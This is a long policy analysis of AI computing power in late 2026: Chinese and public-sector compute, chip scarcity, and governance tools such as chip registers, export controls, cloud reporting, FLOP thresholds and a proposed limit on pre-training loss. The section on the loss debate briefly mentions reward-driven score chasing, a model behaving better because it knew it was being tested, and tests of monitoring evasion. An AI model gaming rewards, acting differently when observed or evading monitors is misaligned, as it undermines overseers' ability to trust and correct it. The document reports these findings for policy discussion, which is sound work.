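Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese data center than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. It has about 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use. The site could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about four months at 40 percent utilisation. By the third quarter of 2027 it may have 388,000 H100e, enough for two such runs at once.

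Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, especially at a few large sites in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they rented the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in November 2026. This was a fifth of all their computing power but a third of what they could use for frontier training, because the rented chips are in larger clusters. These shares imply a total of about 6 million H100 equivalents, with 3.6 million suitable for frontier training. ChinaTalk calls the figures illustrative, and the total is more than twice its April estimate, partly because ChinaTalk has since built a new model.

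Even if the true total is half as large, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 2 percent of the chips suitable for frontier training. Chinese companies as a group can therefore obtain enough chips for such a run. Their access to rented chips is less secure, because a US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply most large data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. Oracle had cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent earlier that month.

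Training on Chinese chips alone is possible but less proven. Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If those chips were as fast as the average Huawei accelerator of 2025, they would equal about 33,000 H100e. But according to an analysis that ChinaTalk cites, six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

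Chinese developers also have much less money to spend. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Goldman Sachs projected that the five US hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, and the main Chinese ones $102 billion (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

### Governments and universities

Governments used to own many of the largest AI computers. In 2019 the fastest was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025, Colossus 1 was more than 50 times as fast. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about two weeks on Colossus 1 and about two years on Summit.

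*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, companies' share of the total performance rose from 40 to 80 percent, and the public sector's fell below 20 percent. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Over six years, the gap between them therefore widened by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2.7}{1.9}\right)^6 \approx 8$$

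The dataset may slightly exaggerate the fall in the public share. It includes a system only if, when it began operating, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system. As companies built faster systems, this threshold rose and smaller public machines stopped qualifying. The threshold doesn't affect the difference between the leading systems, because they are far above it.

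Public supercomputers can still train language models. Apertus was trained on up to 4,096 GPUs of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. But even if each of those GPUs were as fast as an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them almost two years.

A government could close this gap for one run, since $180 million is a modest sum in a national budget, but few have chosen to. Congress approved $30 million to continue the National AI Research Resource through fiscal year 2026. The program gives US researchers access to computing. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, $30 million would buy about 11.5 million GPU-hours, a sixth of what the run needs, and the program has to divide that among many projects. A university has little chance of training a frontier model unless a company or government gives it access to a cluster.

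### Do scarce chips keep newcomers out?

Some people argue that only a few companies and their closest partners can train frontier models, because those companies own most of the chips. The 2026 chip shortage strengthens this argument. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on the growth of AI computing. TSMC's chief executive had said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more manufacturing capacity.

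The shortage also showed in rental prices. The H100 cost more to rent in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though a chip normally gets cheaper to rent as faster ones replace it. CNAS expected the shortage to last at least through 2026, because TSMC and the main memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

The higher price is a small obstacle. An increase of 30 percent adds about $40 million to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company that can raise $140 million can probably raise $180 million. Newcomers face a greater obstacle because suppliers tend to favour large, established customers. TSMC reserves capacity for companies with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, and long contracts can leave none for others at any price. Cloud companies have a similar reason to favour a customer that commits billions of dollars over several years rather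 than one that wants 32,000 chips for three months.

Anthropic could also outbid most newcomers, because its revenue from paying customers is several times the cost of the computing used to serve them. Colossus 1 was a rare chance to rent a very large site at short notice, and it went to a company that already had more than a million H100e.

CNAS is mainly concerned with how fast the whole industry can grow, and with researchers who can't pay higher prices. It expects well-funded AI companies to pay them. Its evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the shortage excludes universities and small companies first and slows the expansion of large ones, which is a narrower claim than that only a few firms can train a frontier model.

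Others respond that a frontier run uses very little of the supply. Even the owners outside the hyperscalers and China had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, in theory enough for more than 150 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The world therefore has enough chips for another developer, but fewer are available than this total suggests. OpenAI and others already rent many of them, xAI owns some and uses them itself, and many of the rest are in clusters too small for a frontier run.

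Better training methods also reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Suppose they cut the compute required to a third each year. A developer could then match a $180 million run a year later for $60 million, or for $78 million if rental prices rose by another 30 percent. A shortage would have to triple prices every year to cancel the improvement. But the leaders can use the same methods, and CNAS notes that greater efficiency hasn't reduced total demand for chips. Lower costs therefore don't necessarily make it easier for other developers to catch up.

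Chinese developers of open-weight models have stayed close behind the leaders with less hardware. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates the US lead at about 6.5 months. The institute calculated that, without distillation, a 16-fold US advantage in training compute would produce a lead of about 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. On that estimate, a developer with a quarter of the leaders' training compute would trail them by about half a year.

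Distillation recovers about half of the 13 months. It works only while someone else pays to train a stronger model and the developer can still get that model's answers. It also doesn't supply the chips needed to serve users, a point ChinaTalk makes about both distilled and stolen models.

A lead measured in months is also an average across many abilities. A joint US and UK assessment found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, did significantly worse than the newest US models on cybersecurity tasks. In a March 2026 comparison of which answers people preferred, the best US model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one.

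The low price of a single run doesn't include the experiments needed to make it work. The next table shows the estimated amount a developer would spend on R&D computing in a year if it made one run of 10²⁶ FLOP and divided its budget as each of three companies did.

| Budget divided like | Final runs' share of R&D computing | R&D computing for the year | H100s running all year at $2.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
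| OpenAI | 9.6% | $1.9 billion | 82,000 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $1.5 billion | 64,000 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $0.8 billion | 35,000 |

Those companies' runs differed in size and number, so the table is only a rough guide. It suggests that a newcomer needs $1 billion to $2 billion a year for computing and a fleet between half and the full size of Horinger. Large technology companies, rich governments and a few well-funded start-ups could manage this if they ordered accelerators early enough.

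Keeping up with the leaders costs far more. OpenAI's $50 billion for computing in 2026 is more than 25 times the highest estimate in the table, and much of that money depends on having customers. The concentration of chips and the need for revenue to pay for them therefore limit how many companies can lead, but they are a much weaker barrier to training a model that is six months or a year behind.

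## What does the size of the share mean for compute governance?

Compute governance is policy that acts on AI through the chips and data centers it needs. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 0.1 percent of the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by mid-2026, which is less than the error in a count of the world's chips. A government could still find the run, because it draws as much power as a town. The small share therefore favours rules for large sites and large companies over rules that have to account for nearly every chip.

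### Four properties of chips

The best-known case for compute governance is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper argues that chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models, which anyone can copy. Chips are detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse to provide them) and quantifiable, and only a few companies make them. Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. The researchers disagree about which policies would be desirable.

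A frontier run is large enough in absolute terms to be easy to detect. With their surrounding equipment, 32,000 H100s draw about 46 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 38,000 American homes. The 160,000 H100s for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP draw about 230 megawatts. Newer Blackwell systems would need 26 and 132 megawatts for the same computing power, and the smaller run would fit into about 176 racks.

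Satellite images and permits can reveal a site of this size, but not what its chips are doing. A single training run looks much the same from outside as hundreds of other loads. The chips shipped in 2026 alone would draw roughly 25 gigawatts, and most of them are used to serve users, run experiments or choose advertisements.

The small share weakens excludability more. A buyer who wants to train one model needs only a thousandth of the stock, so nearly all suppliers would have to refuse the buyer to prevent the run. If most refused, the buyer would face higher costs and delays but could still train the model.

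Chip use is easy to measure, even for a cloud company that knows nothing about its customer's software. If a customer rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days, a training run on those chips can use at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 5 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit. The cloud company could report such a customer on that basis.

Having few chip manufacturers helps regulators even if one training run uses only a small share of the supply. A regulator could record new chips as they leave a few companies' factories instead of searching for them later. But the record would be incomplete if some manufacturers didn't take part. If Huawei didn't, for example, the record would have missed its 2025 output of about 530,000 H100e, which would be enough for 16 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

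### What a 99 percent count leaves out

An international register of AI chips is one of the policies the 19 researchers describe. Suppose the world has $S$ chips and a run needs $n$ of them. To leave too few unregistered chips for one run, the register has to cover more than

$$1 - \frac{n}{S}$$

of the stock. The table applies this to 90-day runs and assumes that the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

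| Date | Stock (H100e) | Missing from a 99% register | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP that would fit | Runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that would fit | Coverage that leaves less than one 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 6 | 1 | 99.84% |
| Mid-2026 | 32 million | 320,000 | 10 | 2 | 99.90% |
| End of 2026 | 50 million | 500,000 | 15 | 3 | 99.94% |
| End of 2027 | 125 million | 1.25 million | 39 | 7 | 99.97% |

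Nobody knows the world's stock of AI accelerators to within 5 percent, so nobody could confirm that a register covered the required 99.9 percent of it.

A register that started at the end of 2026 and recorded only new chips would also omit the 50 million H100e already sold. Those chips would make up 40 percent of the stock after one year and 16 percent after two.

The table overstates the problem because it treats the missing chips as if they were all in one place. Scattered chips can't readily host a frontier run, so a regulator could concentrate on large clusters. Even if every chip sold by mid-2026 were in a cluster of 32,000 H100e, there would be only 1,000 clusters. The cut-off for regulating a cluster should be lower than that, because about 8,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. There could be at most 4,000 clusters of that size, and the real number must be far smaller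 because the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

This also fits the first safeguard that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends, which is to exempt small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. The exemption would protect the privacy of most chip owners, and a regulator would lose little oversight of frontier training because those owners' chips could not host a frontier run.

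### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some through. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That is about 3 percent of all the computing power sold by then, which is small by the standards of customs enforcement but very large compared with what one training run uses.

| Estimate | Smuggled (H100e) | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once | Runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once | Smuggling that controls would have to stop to leave less than one 10²⁶ run |
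|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 9 | 1 | 89% |
| Median | 660,000 | 20 | 4 | 95% |
| High | 1.6 million | 50 | 10 | 98% |

Many buyers share these chips, so the number of runs they could support in practice is lower. Even stopping all smuggling would not prevent a Chinese frontier run, because Chinese companies officially owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and rent more abroad.

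Export controls can still slow Chinese developers in proportion to the computing power they remove. ChinaTalk put China's total at 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, so removing 660,000 would cut it by about 24 percent. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of training compute is worth a little over three months. If China's training compute fell in proportion to its total, the US lead would therefore grow by a little over a month. This suggests that smuggling matters, but less than a comparison with the size of one run implies.

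Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports stronger controls. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has asked Congress to pass three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also argues that the US has ways to restrain China other than racing it, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the main argument against the controls in May 2025, when he called them a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huawei's output partly supports that argument, although it is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

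### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security bill would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location after export. The check would show whether a chip was still in the country its buyer had declared.

About 28 percent of AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States since 2022. If the same share of 2026 shipments goes abroad, that is 8.4 million H100e. Of those chips, 99.6 percent would have to respond to checks to leave less than one run of 10²⁶ FLOP unaccounted for. If 1 percent stopped responding because of faults or poor connections, inspectors would have to account for 84,000 H100e, enough for more than two such runs.

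A useful system would therefore need to look for patterns in which chips disappear. Faults should be spread across many owners, while a diverted shipment would make many of one buyer's chips disappear at once, so location checks could expose a large diversion well before they reached 99 percent coverage. The checks would not work on chips sold without the feature unless owners could add it through software.

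Nvidia argued in August 2025 against building "kill switches" and back doors into chips, because hackers could use them too. This objection is strongest against another policy on the 19 researchers' list, which would let an authority enforce rules on a chip remotely. Confirming a chip's location takes much less control over the hardware, but it still reveals where a customer's computers are.

### Checks on cloud customers

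Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are well placed to see who is training what. A government could require these companies to verify the identity of large customers and report very large jobs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists such reporting as an option, and warns that it could leak commercial secrets and threaten personal privacy.

Checks by the five US hyperscalers would cover 71 percent of AI computing power. The other 29 percent came to about 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, in theory enough for 180 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rule requiring checks also has to cover some smaller providers. A provider whose largest cluster holds 1,000 chips can't host a frontier run, and a rule for every provider with a cluster above 8,000 H100e would cover nearly all the providers that can host one. Regulators would also have to combine reports from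 different providers, since each sees only its own part of a customer's computing.

A customer who rents enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP pays about $180 million. Few customers spend that much, so the checks would not affect ordinary users. But they wouldn't cover Google, Meta or xAI when those companies train on their own chips. A rule for cloud customers therefore needs a matching duty for companies that own their chips.

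A related US rule of November 2026 already requires a licence for most large data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's illustrative estimate is that Chinese companies rented 1.2 million H100e of computing abroad that month, almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Controlling rented clusters may therefore matter more for Chinese frontier training than closing the remaining gaps in customs enforcement.

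### Verifying a pause or a cap

An international agreement to pause frontier training or cap the size of runs would be the hardest of these policies to verify, because a single hidden run could defeat it. Inspectors would have to cover nearly every cluster capable of such a run. They would also have to distinguish training from inference on the same chips, since a pause on training would presumably let companies keep serving users. The 19 researchers suggest monitoring workloads in ways that preserve privacy, but say some of their ideas still need fundamental research.

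Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP prompted a debate about whether such agreements could work. One commenter, backslashN, called it "really bad news" for proposals that depend on verifying compute. One of those proposals, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than the planners assumed, clusters too small to be inspected could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects are easier than the planners assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

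Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since have cut the requirement to a third. If so, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, or 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and matching a later model would take more. A cluster of that size is hard to hide. Nesov's figures are guesses, but the most dangerous model may be one of the exceptions to Kaplan's disclosure.

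The larger problem for a treaty is that the share of the chip stock a violator needs can shrink over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, while the stock grows 2.5-fold, that share falls by a factor of 7.5 each year.

| End of year | H100s for 90 days | Stock (H100e) | Share that a violator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32,000 | 50 million | 0.064% |
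| 2027 | 11,000 | 125 million | 0.009% |
| 2028 | 3,600 | 313 million | 0.001% |

A treaty that limited only training would therefore become harder to verify every year. One that also restricted chip production or the spread of new algorithms would last longer, but it would burden everyone who uses AI chips. Plan A's requirement to publish algorithms would shorten the time a treaty lasts.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He also thinks developers can build advanced AI safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since the worry about rivals applies only to a unilateral pause.

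Slowing AI development may not require a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that US limits on compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so developers can give up a large share of their compute and lose relatively little ability. At a little over three months per doubling of training compute, US developers who halved theirs would fall back about three months. Chinese developers also learn from American models, and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. The US could verify such a limit within its own borders, without counting chips in China.

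### What the legal thresholds mean in chips

Several laws set thresholds based on the size of the training run rather than the number of chips. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
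| Power before cooling | 4.6 megawatts | 46 megawatts |
| Rent at $2.60 per H100-hour | $18 million | $180 million |
| Share of chips sold by mid-2026 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Time on all of Colossus 2 | 6 hours | 2.6 days |

The EU Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's duties depend on revenue as well as compute. A company above the compute line with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model it releases, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A company above the line with less revenue only has to publish a high-level report. New York amended its law to match California's more closely, and the changes take effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls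 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Congress is considering a national version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that such rules would cover 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 if the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, and 45 to 148 if it were 10²⁶ (90 percent intervals). They also expected each year to add more models than the one before. The lower threshold could easily cover that many, since a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $18 million. The forecast for the higher threshold looks less secure, because it assumed that training compute would keep growing, and Anthropic has since advanced the frontier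 mostly without crossing 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kumar and Manning found that a threshold tied to the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models than a fixed one. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year. Grok 4 is the largest known run, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If xAI then released a model that took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, which would exempt many of the strongest Claude models because they were trained more efficiently.

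### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but a good first filter, which regulators can use to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of each model's abilities then determine which precautions it needs.

A filter has to work early and with little effort. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, but no one can test a model until it has been trained. The calculation is simple, and a cloud company can help verify it without learning how the model works. Training cost also rises with compute, so the rules exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler also thought the filter was hard to evade, because a developer who used less compute would generally get a weaker model.

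They recognised that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and ability, but thought this might happen gradually. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it happened within about two years, at least for one leading developer. The weakness matters most for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover a Claude model that used a third of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the rest of the defence would still apply.

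Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most 14 percent in the cases they knew of. This advice has aged worse, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, pre-training alone comes to 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the model would fall below the higher threshold. The EU Act's explanatory text and the FRONTIER bill avoid this by including the later stages.

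### Strong models below the line

Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心, he wrote that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even without limiting the speed of its research. A law that used that threshold could then miss the leading models altogether.

One large model is enough to make a company a "frontier developer" under the FRONTIER bill, but most of the duties apply to its frontier models. The company must cover each of these models in its safety framework and publish a report before deploying one. A weaker model from an inefficient developer could therefore need a report when a stronger one trained on less compute would not. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said the 10²⁶ compute threshold already left one incident, involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face, outside the rules.

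Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Anthropic would limit the threshold to large developers because an equally efficient small company could cross it for under $20 million.

The FRONTIER bill would make such a correction difficult. It would let the regulator raise the compute line but not lower it, and the review every two years would cover only whether an increase is warranted. Heim and Koessler gave better algorithms as a reason to lower a line and cheaper computing, which brings in more small developers, as a reason to raise it. Under the bill, Congress would have to pass a new law to respond to the change that Anthropic disclosed.

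### Limiting pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on November 22, 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is the loss after pre-training, measured on text the model has not seen. If the model gives each correct next token $x_i$ a probability $p(x_i)$, its average loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i)$$

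Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. At a loss of 0.99, about what GPT-3.5 scores on OpenAI's own code, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, the perplexity is 2.1.

Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as loss fell, often without anyone predicting them. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and its newest internal model had already reached 0.732. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

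A limit based on loss would catch an efficient model that a FLOP threshold misses, because loss responds to better algorithms as well as larger runs. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, called loss much better than compute alone for this reason, in a comment that thezvi reprints. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the proposal, which came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* notes that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it should begin.

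Kaplan replied on December 4. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued against using loss as a limit because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. OpenAI's models illustrate this. The scores below, reported by 机器之心, come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
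|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, across three generations of Claude Sonnet, loss stayed at 0.279 while scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss, whereas to look weaker on tests of ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. His remaining objection is that limiting pre-training would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell as models grew larger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence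 preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki listed among his measure's weaknesses that it does not capture reinforcement learning, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add post-training tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a new model helps with research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also raised the problem that developers could use the time during a pre-training limit to find better ways to train models.

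For now, nobody could enforce a common limit on loss. OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on different data, so OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2 don't show which model is better. Outsiders also can't estimate loss from the size of a building or an electricity bill. Hardware records can show some of what loss omits, such as reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of chip-time. In the earlier example, it took a fifth of the FLOP but half of the chip-hours.

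### Regulating the companies with very large fleets

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models or uses. They compare this to financial services and insurance, where American law regulates companies because risky products change quickly. An AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing used to run it, so a rule about training can soon become outdated.

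The small share of a single run strengthens the case for regulating companies. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, so a rule about those runs covers little of the other nine-tenths. A company-level rule can cover experiments, models that the company never releases and AI agents that do research. It is also much less sensitive to measurement errors. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 equalled about 54 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an estimate that was wrong by 30 percent would still identify OpenAI as a very large developer, whereas an error of 0.1 percent in a world register could hide a whole run.

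Current proposals combine criteria for the company with a compute threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's criteria, and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office describes those of the FRONTIER bill.

| Rule | Compute line | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, heavier duties | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
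| FRONTIER bill, large developer | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| FRONTIER bill, very large developer | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year |

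The $1 billion in the FRONTIER bill's spending test would keep about 15,000 H100s running for three years if a company spent it all on computing. A newcomer that did one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year and the research behind it would probably pass the test within about 15 months. But a company's revenue or spending counts only once it has crossed the compute line. If Kaplan is right that a leader could keep every run below 10²⁶ FLOP, it could spend tens of billions of dollars without being covered by the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would avoid this if spending alone were enough for a company to be covered.

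A government could go further and limit how much of a company's computing goes to making AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define this work in a way that companies could not evade by relabelling it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, but it would discourage safety research and public access to models.

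Such a limit would have to be strict to have much effect. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, the speed of progress depends on research computing raised to the power 0.45. Halving research computing would slow progress by only 27 percent, and halving the speed would take a cut of almost 80 percent. The exponent is an assumption, but the general point should hold as long as researchers can partly make up for lost experiments with better ideas.

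Only someone inside the company can check such a limit. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor how it divides its computing power and give them access like that of its internal risk staff. OpenAI made a similar commitment. According to thezvi, the access has so far fallen short of what the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A law could require that access, but it would also need rules to keep what the evaluators learn confidential.

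Rules for the largest companies would leave much of the world's hardware uncovered. The five developers with the most computing used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The other 14 million or so would be enough for more than 400 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, if they were in suitable clusters. Smaller developers can also follow the leaders cheaply. At their disclosed spending rates, neither MiniMax nor Z.ai would reach the FRONTIER bill's $1 billion threshold in three years on R&D computing alone. *California SB 53* (2025) leaves this gap open for now, but its findings state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need additional legislation.
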